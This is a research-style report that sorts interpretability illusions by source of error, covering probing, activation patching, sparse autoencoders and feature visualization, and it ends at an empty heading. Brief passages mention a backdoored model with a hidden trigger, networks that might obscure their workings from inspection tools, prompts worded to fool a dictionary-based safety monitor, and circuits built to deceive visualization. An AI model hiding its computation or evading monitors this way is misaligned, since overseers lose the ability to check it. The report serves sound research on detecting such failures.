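# How interpretability evidence misleads researchers, sorted by the source of the error

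## What does it mean for interpretability evidence to mislead?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to narrow that gap by examining a network's internal computations and, where possible, altering them to see what changes.

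Interpretability findings are statements such as "this neuron detects French place names" or "these components recall where a landmark is". Except in toy networks whose weights somebody wrote by hand, researchers have no known correct answer to check such a statement against. They have to judge it by the evidence for it, and several statements backed by persuasive evidence later proved false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, concedes that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

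### The parts of a network

A language model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Like most current language models, this one is a transformer. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a series of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector rather than replacing it, so the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the updates from all the layers so far.

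Each layer makes two updates. Attention moves information between positions, for example from "Eiffel Tower" to the final word "in", where the model has to produce the next word. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the residual stream:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)
MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

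The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a longer list of numbers. The function σ acts on each number separately; a common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. W₂ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream, and the numbers in the long list can affect the rest of the network only through W₂. Each entry in that list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

In an invented example, an MLP layer has only two neurons, and their activations at the word "in" are (4, 2) for the Eiffel Tower sentence and (1, 3) for the Colosseum sentence. Both neurons are active for both sentences, so neither separates France from Italy by being on or off. The first activation minus the second does separate them, because it is +2 for the Eiffel Tower and −2 for the Colosseum. This difference corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and much of the field works on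 the assumption that networks represent many concepts as such directions. A subspace is the same idea with more than one dimension.

### Four methods and what researchers infer from them

A researcher might use **probing** to find out whether the layer represents a landmark's country. They would collect a thousand sentences, label each one "France" or "elsewhere", store the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. They would then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences held back from training. In the two-neuron layer, a linear probe could succeed by subtracting the second activation from the first and checking the sign.

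When a probe predicts the country from a layer's activations with high accuracy, researchers usually infer that the layer represents the country, and they take the weights of a linear probe as its direction. High accuracy shows only that the activations carry enough information for a classifier to recover the label. Later layers may ignore that information, so Barez and colleagues recommend probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses that interventions can then test. Bereska and Gavves (2024) also warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a probe's success may depend more on its own capacity to learn than on the network's representations.

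In **activation patching**, the researcher intervenes on the model's activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with the same two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

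A common score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers. Let M be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If M is +4 on the Eiffel Tower sentence, −4 on the Colosseum sentence and +2 after the patch, the patch has recovered 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. The choice of sentences limits what this score can measure. Because both answers are cities, a patch between these two runs cannot identify the components that make the model answer with a city at all. Sharkey and colleagues make this point about a similar pair.

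The direction in which researchers move activations also matters. Moving them from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each produce "Paris" alone, the first test identifies both as sufficient, but the second identifies neither as necessary. Ablation is similar to the second test. The researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average.

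Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If a and b are the activations on the two sentences and v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b) v

With a = (4, 2), b = (1, 3) and v pointing along "first minus second", the result is (3, 1). The difference between the neurons now has its Eiffel Tower value of 2, while their sum keeps its Colosseum value of 4. When such a patch changes the output as predicted, researchers usually infer that the direction carries the concept in the network's own computation.

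**Dictionary learning.** Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Dictionary learning tries to recover those directions without labels. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

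z = ReLU(W_in h + b), ĥ = W_out z

The columns of W_out are the dictionary entries, and z holds the amount of each. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose the dictionary for the two-neuron layer has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), which a researcher has labelled "France", "Italy" and "landmark". The Eiffel Tower activation (4, 2) is then 2 units of France plus 2.83 of landmark, but it is also 4 units of France plus 2 of Italy. Both combinations reconstruct the activation, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. The sparsity penalty is lower for the first, because its amounts add up to 4.83 rather than 6.

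Researchers measure how closely the dictionary reproduces the activations, how few entries it needs at a time, and how well the model still performs when the reconstructions replace the originals. In a separate step, a person or a language model labels each entry by studying the passages that activate it most. Researchers would like to infer from these measurements and labels that the entries are the units the network computes with.

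**Visualization** techniques turn a component's behaviour into something a person can look at. The simplest collects the real inputs that activate a neuron most, so that a researcher can look for what they share. Feature visualization instead synthesizes an input, adjusting it step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. A saliency map marks the parts of one input to which the output is most sensitive, often using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel or word changed slightly. Researchers usually infer what a component detects from the first two, and what the model relied on from the third.

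### When evidence is an illusion

In this report, an interpretability illusion is evidence that seems to support a claim about what a network represents or computes but would look much the same if the claim were false. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In an illusion, these two probabilities are close.

Other authors apply the term "illusion" to the explanation rather than the evidence. Sharkey and colleagues define illusions as convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines them as explanations that look valid but don't reflect the computation. Defining the term by the evidence is more practical, because researchers seldom learn for certain that a claim about a large network is false, but they can often find out whether the evidence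 would have appeared even if it were. Under this definition, a true claim can rest on illusory evidence.

*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which a dead fish in a brain scanner appeared to react to photographs of people. In the paper, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT language model with random weights, then trained a simple probe to predict whether each review was favourable. The probe did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing about film reviews. Accuracy at that level therefore cannot be evidence that a trained network has learned anything about them.

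"If the claim were false" covers more than one case, because a claim can be false in different ways. The random network is a distant alternative. A much closer one is a trained network whose activations encode the landmark's country but which reaches "Paris" by some other route. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) quantifies this by showing that what a finite experiment can establish depends on the distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim. Getting a better result than a random network therefore doesn't rule out the closer alternatives.

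Some claims are too vague to rule out alternatives. For example, "This neuron is about France" excludes very little until the researcher states which inputs should activate the neuron and what should happen when it is removed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires falsifiable claims about a model's internal failures to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure.

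The same evidence can also be sound for one claim and misleading for another. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. This is good evidence that the probe could serve as an alarm, but weak evidence that the model's misbehaviour depends on the direction the probe picked out.

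Three other problems can look like illusions: random noise, coding errors, and networks that obscure their workings. The same authors also tested many components of the random BERT's activations for correlation with the review's sentiment, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Some passed, as about one in twenty will by chance, and a standard statistical correction removes them. Effects that are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network are harder to deal with, and more data will not remove them. If a coding error leaks the labels into the stored activations, fixing the code makes the finding vanish, whereas an illusion persists when the code is correct, and other teams can reproduce it. Finally, Bereska and Gavves discuss the possibility that capable networks might learn to obscure their workings from the tools that examine them. Illusions do not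 depend on such concealment and occur in ordinary networks.

Misleading evidence can also be divided into false positives, which support a structure or role that is not there, and false negatives, which suggest that a real one is absent. Makelov and colleagues say that, ideally, a patch should work if and only if the patched component or subspace faithfully represents the concept in the model's computation. By this standard, a patch gives a false positive if it works without such a representation, and a false negative if it fails despite one. Ablation can also give a false negative, when removing a component has little effect because normally inactive backup components take over. The definition covers both kinds of error, because "this component plays no role" is also a claim, and a researcher might see no effect even if that claim were false.

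### Where the error enters

Errors can enter at each step of a study, and the steps usually come in the same order. The researcher chooses inputs, may intervene on the activations, may fit a second model to them, computes a score and draws a conclusion.

| Source | What it covers | A possible error in the landmark model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The sentences, images or other examples the researcher runs through the network | Every French landmark in the set has a French-looking name, so spelling passes for location |
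| Intervention | The change the researcher makes to the activations | The patch creates a combination of activations that never occurs in normal runs, and "Paris" comes out by an abnormal route |
| Fitted surrogate model | Any model the researcher fits to the network and studies in its place | A flexible probe works out the country from traces of the spelling, a step the network itself never performs |
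| Metric | The number that stands for success | An average recovery of 0.75 conceals many sentences on which the patch does nothing |
| Human inference | The step from numbers or pictures to a statement about the network | The researcher takes "a probe can predict the country" to mean "the network uses the country" |

The problem in the first row has occurred in practice. In a study of BERT that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on the dataset.

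Probes and dictionaries are both surrogate models, though researchers usually discuss them separately. Training each one produces a second set of parameters, and the researcher then examines those parameters or their outputs. A simplified copy of the network is also a surrogate model. *The Dead Salmons*, which sorts failures by statistical kind rather than by source, uses the term more broadly, for any explanation of a network.

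Researchers can draw wrong conclusions even when every number is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which distinguishes three kinds of question: what goes together with what, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. It finds that researchers often describe evidence about the first kind of question as if it answered the second or third.

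This reference uses its own rule to decide which source is at fault: *the source is the element whose change, with the others held fixed, makes the finding disappear.* The rule changes one element at a time because conclusions can depend heavily on choices that all look reasonable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared claims about circuits, the groups of components said to produce a behaviour, across defensible variations of the analysis. The claims disagreed in 73 percent of pairs. About 48 percent of the results placed the circuit in early layers and 44 percent in late ones. These figures alone do not identify which choice is responsible for the disagreement.

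The rule needs two conditions. First, the change must be one that a true claim would survive, since almost any finding would disappear on gibberish inputs. Second, human inference counts as the source only when the measurements hold up under the other changes and the conclusion still goes beyond what was measured, since a researcher can remove any illusion by weakening the claim far enough.

Suppose a team trains a linear probe on an early layer with 200 sentences about landmarks, half of them in France. The probe reaches 95 percent accuracy, and the team concludes that the layer represents a landmark's country. A second team tries a simpler probe that compares each activation with the average for each class, and accuracy is still 93 percent. Scoring the original probe a different way also gives a high result. The second team then keeps the original probe and score but trains and tests on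 new sentences, in which French-looking names are as common outside France as inside it. These sentences include Omaha Beach, which is in Normandy, and the Château Frontenac, a hotel in Quebec. Accuracy drops to 52 percent. The study involved no intervention and the wording of the claim did not change, so the error came from the original inputs, in which the spelling of a landmark's name predicted its location.

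Some misleading findings have two sources of error. If the first team had used a large nonlinear probe, and a linear probe did no better than guessing on the original sentences, the finding would have depended on both the French-looking names and a probe flexible enough to detect them. Replacing either the names or the probe would then remove the finding. Errors are harder to catch when either of two flaws is enough to produce the finding, because it survives any change made alone. The researcher has to change elements in pairs before it disappears.

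## How did the phrase "interpretability illusion" come into use?

Researchers were warning about misleading interpretations well before "interpretability illusion" became a common term. Makelov and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for the general point that interpretability techniques can mislead people about a model's behaviour. The conference version of their paper cites Lipton, along with later work, for the more specific complaint that people often fail to say exactly what they want from an interpretation and easily come to feel that they understand a model when they do not. These two problems are connected, because a researcher who hasn't said what an interpretation must achieve will struggle to notice when it fails.

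In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular saliency methods produced similar maps whether or not the network had been trained. The sanity checks in the title are routine tests that a method should pass before anyone relies on it. Later authors listed the result among interpretability illusions.

### From neurons to patches and dictionaries

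Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, all at Google Research, published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* in April 2021. They put the phrase in quotation marks in the abstract, as writers often do with an unfamiliar term. Somebody may have used it earlier, but later authors cite this paper for it. The illusion concerned the apparent meaning of single neurons. One BERT neuron, for example, seemed to respond to questions about song titles in one dataset and to sentences about dated historical events in another.

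"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes the illusion in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, a neuron seems to encode one simple concept when it really encodes something far more complex. In the body of the paper, the illusion is that a consistent pattern in one dataset does not carry over to others. The second description is much easier to check because it only takes another dataset, whereas the first requires establishing what the neuron really encodes, which is hard.

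Bolukbasi and colleagues also allow for "dataset-level concepts", directions that have a meaning only within the region of activation space where one dataset's sentences fall. "Song titles" could then be a fair description of the neuron's behaviour on the first dataset, but it would be a mistake to extend that description to English in general.

In 2023, Georg Lange, Aleksandar Makelov and Neel Nanda applied the phrase to activation patching, first in a post on the LessWrong forum and then, in November, in a full paper. The BERT researchers had only looked at which sentences activated a neuron most, so a natural response to their result was to intervene on the network as well and see whether the output changed. Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can mislead too, because a patch can change the output as predicted by switching on a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

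Makelov and colleagues mostly apply the word "illusion" to the patched subspace, but when they discuss fact editing they apply it to a mistaken inference. To edit a fact, a researcher slightly alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such an edit can work through a normally inactive pathway, much as patching can. Makelov and colleagues do not count that as a sign that something is wrong, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. The illusion, they argue, is to assume that a successful edit proves that the layer stored the fact.

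Their paper also has a section headed "Interpretability Illusions", which brings together earlier results that had gone by other names. Besides the saliency maps and the BERT neurons, it includes two quite different cases:

- Robert Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit into a trained network in order to fool interpretability methods.
- Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that patching a whole component can give a false negative, because backup components take over.

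With these additions, the label covered deliberate deception and failures to notice real structure, as well as honest mistakes in which researchers see structure that is not there. The shorter conference version leaves out the example from McGrath and colleagues.

In December 2023, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues) used the phrase for a problem with simplified copies of a network, which can match the original closely on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new ones. In the body of the paper, the usual term is "generalization gap", which is more neutral and covers errors in both directions, since some of the copies did worse than the original on new inputs and one kind did better. A researcher under this kind of illusion hasn't mislabelled any neuron or direction, but trusts the copy and so expects the network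 to fail where it succeeds, or the reverse.

By 2024 people were using the phrase for a genre of research. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* (2024), an informal forum post, mentions an "extensive and growing literature on interpretability illusions" and adds an example in which an intervention works on average only because of its effect on part of the data. One commenter replied that this was a general weakness of methods that depend on a chosen dataset. This weakness is older than the phrase, and researchers had already shown it in several earlier techniques, including Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

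Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) first released their study in May 2025 under a title that included the words "Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders". They found that changing a single token in a prompt can substantially alter which of the autoencoder's dictionary entries are active, while the language model's own activations hardly change. Researchers had misled themselves in most of the earlier examples, but Li and colleagues were concerned with other people misleading them, such as a user who words a harmful prompt so that a monitoring system built on the dictionary classifies it as harmless. They later dropped the phrase and renamed the paper *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

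### The objection to the word

The main challenge to the label came in January 2024 from researchers who had developed distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Makelov and colleagues used to find their subspaces. DAS uses gradient descent to learn which subspace to patch. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) put the phrase in quotation marks because they reject it. They call the findings "simply discoveries about distributed representations", meaning representations spread across many neurons.

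They argue that DAS exists to find structure that methods limited to single neurons would miss. If patching a direction changes the output, that is a fact about the network, and a good method should reveal it. They agree with Makelov and colleagues that the effect is probably common. They consider the evidence for it in real language models weak, but say a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure" and no cause for worry.

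Wu and colleagues also point out that a network can have more than one reasonable description. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. Wu and colleagues compare this network to the calculation x − x + x, which can be seen as copying x in two ways. If both descriptions fit, it is hard to say why one should count as an illusion.

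Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that calling an explanation illusory requires some notion of the true one, which is hard to define. They also concede that in their tiny network, a change of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the meaningful one. For real language models, they answer that attention heads and MLP layers are sensible units of explanation because many studies have found that these components have different functions. They add that they could find an "illusory" direction even after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers. This last point is more persuasive because it doesn't require agreement on the true explanation. If such a direction can be found whatever the layer has learned, finding one is only weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

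Wu and colleagues also argue that some of the results are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. According to Wu and colleagues, many directions could probably achieve a seemingly perfect score under those conditions without providing a meaningful explanation. This criticism fits poorly with their rejection of the word "illusion", because a near-perfect score that can come without a meaningful explanation is misleading evidence.

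Part of the dispute disappears if "illusion" refers to the evidence for a particular claim. Both sides accept that patching certain directions changes the output, and Wu and colleagues are right that this effect is real. But it can still be poor evidence that the network uses those directions in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues already reason this way about fact editing, where the edit is real but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The two sides would still disagree about when a network "uses" a direction, and choosing a different word would not settle that.

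The two camps also overlap. Atticus Geiger is the second author of the reply and also co-wrote the conference version of the patching paper, which Makelov and colleagues published in 2024 with "illusion" still in the title.

### Narrower terms

More recent authors have given particular kinds of illusion their own names. A revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reserves "dead salmon" for cases where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. It treats these cases as a test for only some interpretability illusions. A misleading result may instead depend on something the network learned, as when a trained neuron responds to different things in different datasets. An analysis that correctly finds nothing in a random network could still give a misleading result for such a neuron.

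*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposed another term, "parasite feature", for what arises when a method links two directions that have no causal connection in the network. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. In one example, an intervention makes the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

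The new term reflects the objection from Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues had based much of their case on the null space, the set of directions in which a change has no effect on later computation. Sutter and colleagues accept that an intervention may involve the null space without being misleading. They object instead to joining two causally unrelated directions. They also say that a parasite feature is harmless until somebody mistakes it for part of the network's real algorithm, so the error again lies in the claim made about the feature. However, they acknowledge that they use "causally independent" informally, and they offer conditions that should generally be enough for independence rather than a full definition. Deciding whether a feature is parasitic can therefore raise the same question of what the network is actually doing.

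They do not use the older phrase entirely consistently. They introduce parasite features as "a related set of interpretability illusions", but later describe the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as "a special case of parasite features". Both statements can be true only if "interpretability illusion" has two meanings, a broad one that covers misleading findings in general and a narrow one that covers the specific patching effect.

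### Which senses the definition keeps

The definition used here always concerns the evidence for a particular claim. It keeps most of the older senses, some of them with conditions.

| Sense of "illusion" | Where it appears | Does the definition keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's apparent meaning, or an average effect, holds for only some inputs | Bolukbasi and colleagues; *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* | Yes, if the claim goes beyond those inputs |
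| An intervention has the predicted effect through a route the network does not normally use | Makelov and colleagues; Sutter and colleagues | Yes, if the claim is about normal runs, whether or not the null space is involved |
| A simplified copy matches the network only on familiar inputs | Friedman and colleagues | Yes, if the researcher uses the copy to predict behaviour on new inputs |
| A small change to the input produces a misleading reading | Li and colleagues | Yes, if someone draws a conclusion from the reading; fragility alone is not enough |
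| A test misses a component's real role | McGrath and colleagues, as cited by Makelov and colleagues | Yes, as a false negative |
| An explanation is convincing but wrong | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Sharkey and colleagues | In part; noise and faulty code can also produce wrong explanations |
| A person feels that they understand a model but does not | The conference paper by Makelov and colleagues | No; the definition concerns the evidence, not how anyone feels about it |

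## How can the choice of inputs give a neuron or feature a false meaning?

When researchers judge what a neuron detects by the examples that activate it most, they may miss things it responds to that are absent from their collection of text or images. The top few examples may also not be typical of the other examples that activate it. The same limits apply to directions and the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually call features.

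### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, starting with a single corpus of questions from the website Quora. In these questions, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to song titles. When they ran the same network on other corpora, the neuron's apparent meaning changed. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a corpus of novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket.

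To test how common this was, the team added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712 sentences. For each sentence, they stored BERT's final-layer vector at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. The paper calls each of this vector's 768 entries a neuron, but these are not the MLP neurons described earlier. The team also tried random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions.

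For each neuron or direction, they collected the ten sentences with the highest activations in one corpus. Two annotators read each set of ten and noted any property that at least three sentences shared. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained the top sentences or a random draw.

| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
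|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns changed with the corpus. Across the four corpora, the team counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The gap between 80 and 14 percent makes it unlikely that the annotators merely imagined the patterns. But a random direction is unlikely to have a role of its own in BERT, and its top sentences look about as coherent as a neuron's. Coherent top sentences are therefore poor evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent what those sentences share. The samples are small and come from one model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same effect.

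### Why one direction selects different sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could use a sentence's vector to identify which corpus the sentence came from with high accuracy.

In an invented model that represents each sentence with two numbers, each sentence is a point on a map, and the neuron's activation is how far east the point lies. The questions lie in the north, with questions about songs at (5, 8) and questions about cooking at (2, 8). The encyclopedia sentences lie in the south, with battles at (5, 1) and census figures at (2, 1). The top questions are about songs and the top encyclopedia sentences are about battles, both with an activation of 5. But songs are 7 units from battles and only 3 from cooking, so the model does not treat songs and battles as alike.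 Songs rank first only because they are the easternmost questions in this corpus, and without them the researcher would have found a "cooking neuron".

The second cause, local clustering, explains why the top sentences resemble each other. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the edge of a region often consists of one kind of sentence. To test this, the team measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences are just a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). But both figures are close to zero, so the paper's conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry looks too strong.

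A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top sentences. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of the Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most unusual 10 percent, so these outliers do not explain it.

The third cause is annotator error, since some annotators reported patterns almost three times as often as others.

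The paper also distinguishes three ways in which a network might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A **local concept** is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards them.

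To look for global concepts, the team sorted the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. In any single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of pairs showed one, but only 1.9 percent did in all four. Chance would produce far fewer pairs that pass in all four, so BERT does have some global directions. The words that passed most often were ones like "can", "is" and "was", which are much less specific than a concept like "song titles". Even a neuron with a global concept can be hard to interpret from its top ten sentences, because every sentence involves several concepts and those ten may share a different one.

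*H-Neurons* (2025) used labelled examples from simple factual questions to identify a small set of neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. It reported that these neurons remained accurate in specialized fields. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models in six domains, including law, finance and code. They trained a classifier on the hallucination neurons from one domain and scored it by how often it ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.783 within the same domain and 0.563 in a different one. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. In these models, though, the name "hallucination neuron" is too general, because the neurons predict hallucinations mainly in the domain where researchers found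 them.

### Synthesized inputs

Feature visualization can also give a unit a false meaning, even though it builds an input from random noise instead of searching a corpus. The resulting image may be unlike anything the network normally receives, and a unit can behave differently on such images than it does on ordinary ones.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this possible by building a network in which it happens. They started with Inception-V1, a trained image classifier, and two of its units: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They then trained a detector, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from the synthesis process. This is an easy task, because images look artificial at every stage of synthesis. Three more units combine the signals, with k standing for a very large number:

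B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

Suppose k is 1,000 and a photograph of a feather gives F a value of 9 and D a value of 0. E is 1, so B is 0 and both C and A are 9. During synthesis E is 0, which forces C to 0 and makes A equal to D. A researcher who visualizes A will therefore see a doughnut, even though in photographs A responds only to feathers.

The team could give every unit another unit's picture, or make units display the Mona Lisa, by repeating this circuit across the last layer. The network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

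A second method needs no detector. Synthesized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph, so the team added a term that is zero at every activation level seen in photographs and dominates at higher levels. The synthesized images for all 512 units in one layer of another classifier then looked almost the same, and the classifier's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether an unmodified Inception-V1 processes synthesized and natural images similarly. For each class, they compared the activations that the synthesized image and real photographs produced in every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score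 was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the network processed synthesized and natural images differently through most of its layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is fair for the intermediate steps, but a synthesized image can still show correctly what the final unit detects, even if the network processes it along an unusual path. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), synthesized images for the class "llama" contained diamond-shaped wire fences. Photographs of llamas often show such fences, and the network had apparently learned to rely on them. The synthesized images pointed to a real flaw, which the researcher could confirm by looking at photographs. This fits the advice from Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualization to explore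 ideas rather than confirm them.

Their third argument is mathematical, and is about how well someone could predict a unit's activation on a new input if they knew only the inputs that activate it most and least, along with those two activations. Suppose the input is a single number from 0 to 1, and the activation goes from 0 at input 0 to 1 at input 1 without ever falling. It might stay near 0 until just before input 1 and then rise sharply, or rise sharply just after input 0 and stay near 1. Both functions have the same extremes, so feature visualization gives the same result for both. But at input 0.5 one is near 0 and the other is near 1, so any prediction will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

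Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way, and even for much simpler classes such as convex functions. For any method of predicting activations from the extremes, there is some function with those extremes on which the method's worst error is at least as large as that of always guessing the midpoint. A person also can't reliably tell whether a new input will produce an activation closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless they know that the function changes slowly enough.

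The proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that units in trained networks often behave like the function with a sudden jump, or that a synthesized image is useless alongside other evidence. They are also a reason for caution with real examples, because the ten sentences that activate a neuron most are extremes too.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) extends synthesis to text with a system that writes passages meant to activate a given direction. In a test on 512 sparse autoencoder features, the best of eight passages written for each feature activated it in 89 percent of cases. For 31 percent of the features, that passage produced a stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The activations alone don't show whether the corpus lacked the inputs those features respond to most or the system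 found artificial text that no corpus would contain.

The image that produces the strongest activation isn't always the easiest to interpret. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model of brain responses and synthesized images for an area known to respond to faces. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

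### Averages that hide a minority

A researcher can also run every input in the dataset and still be misled by the average. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes the problem for interventions. Suppose a researcher removes a component, measures the change in some score on every prompt, and concludes from the average that the component matters for the task. If a fraction p of the prompts has a mean effect of μ₁ and the rest have a mean effect of μ₂, the overall average is

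p μ₁ + (1 − p) μ₂

This can be well above zero even if μ₂ is exactly zero. In an invented example, the effect is 4 on 30 percent of prompts and 0 on the other 70 percent, so the average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2. Very different situations produce the same figure:

| Effect on individual prompts | Average | Standard deviation | What the researcher could fairly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 on every prompt | 1.2 | 0 | The component matters for the task |
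| 4 on 30%, 0 on 70% | 1.2 | 1.8 | It matters for one kind of prompt |
| 4 on 60%, −3 on 40% | 1.2 | 3.4 | It helps on some prompts and hurts on others |

The post gives two real cases. In the first, the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some prompts name the giver first, as here, and others name the giver second. One sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the giver was named first.

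Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. As researchers steered harder on a set of questions about gun rights, the average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a substantial share of the individual answers moved the opposite way.

The researchers in these cases had intervened on the model, so intervening does not protect against a poor choice of inputs. The choice of metric can also contribute to the error. In the example with 30 percent of prompts at 4, the effect disappears if the researcher tests only the other prompts or if they report the median.

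The post's author recommends reporting the variance along with the average. If researchers already suspect a factor, such as the order of the names, they can measure how much of the variance it explains. The author warns against trying many factors until one works, or discarding prompts until the variance is small, because either kind of selection can create a tidy result. High variance is only a reason to look further, since it can have harmless causes.

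### Do broader samples solve the problem?

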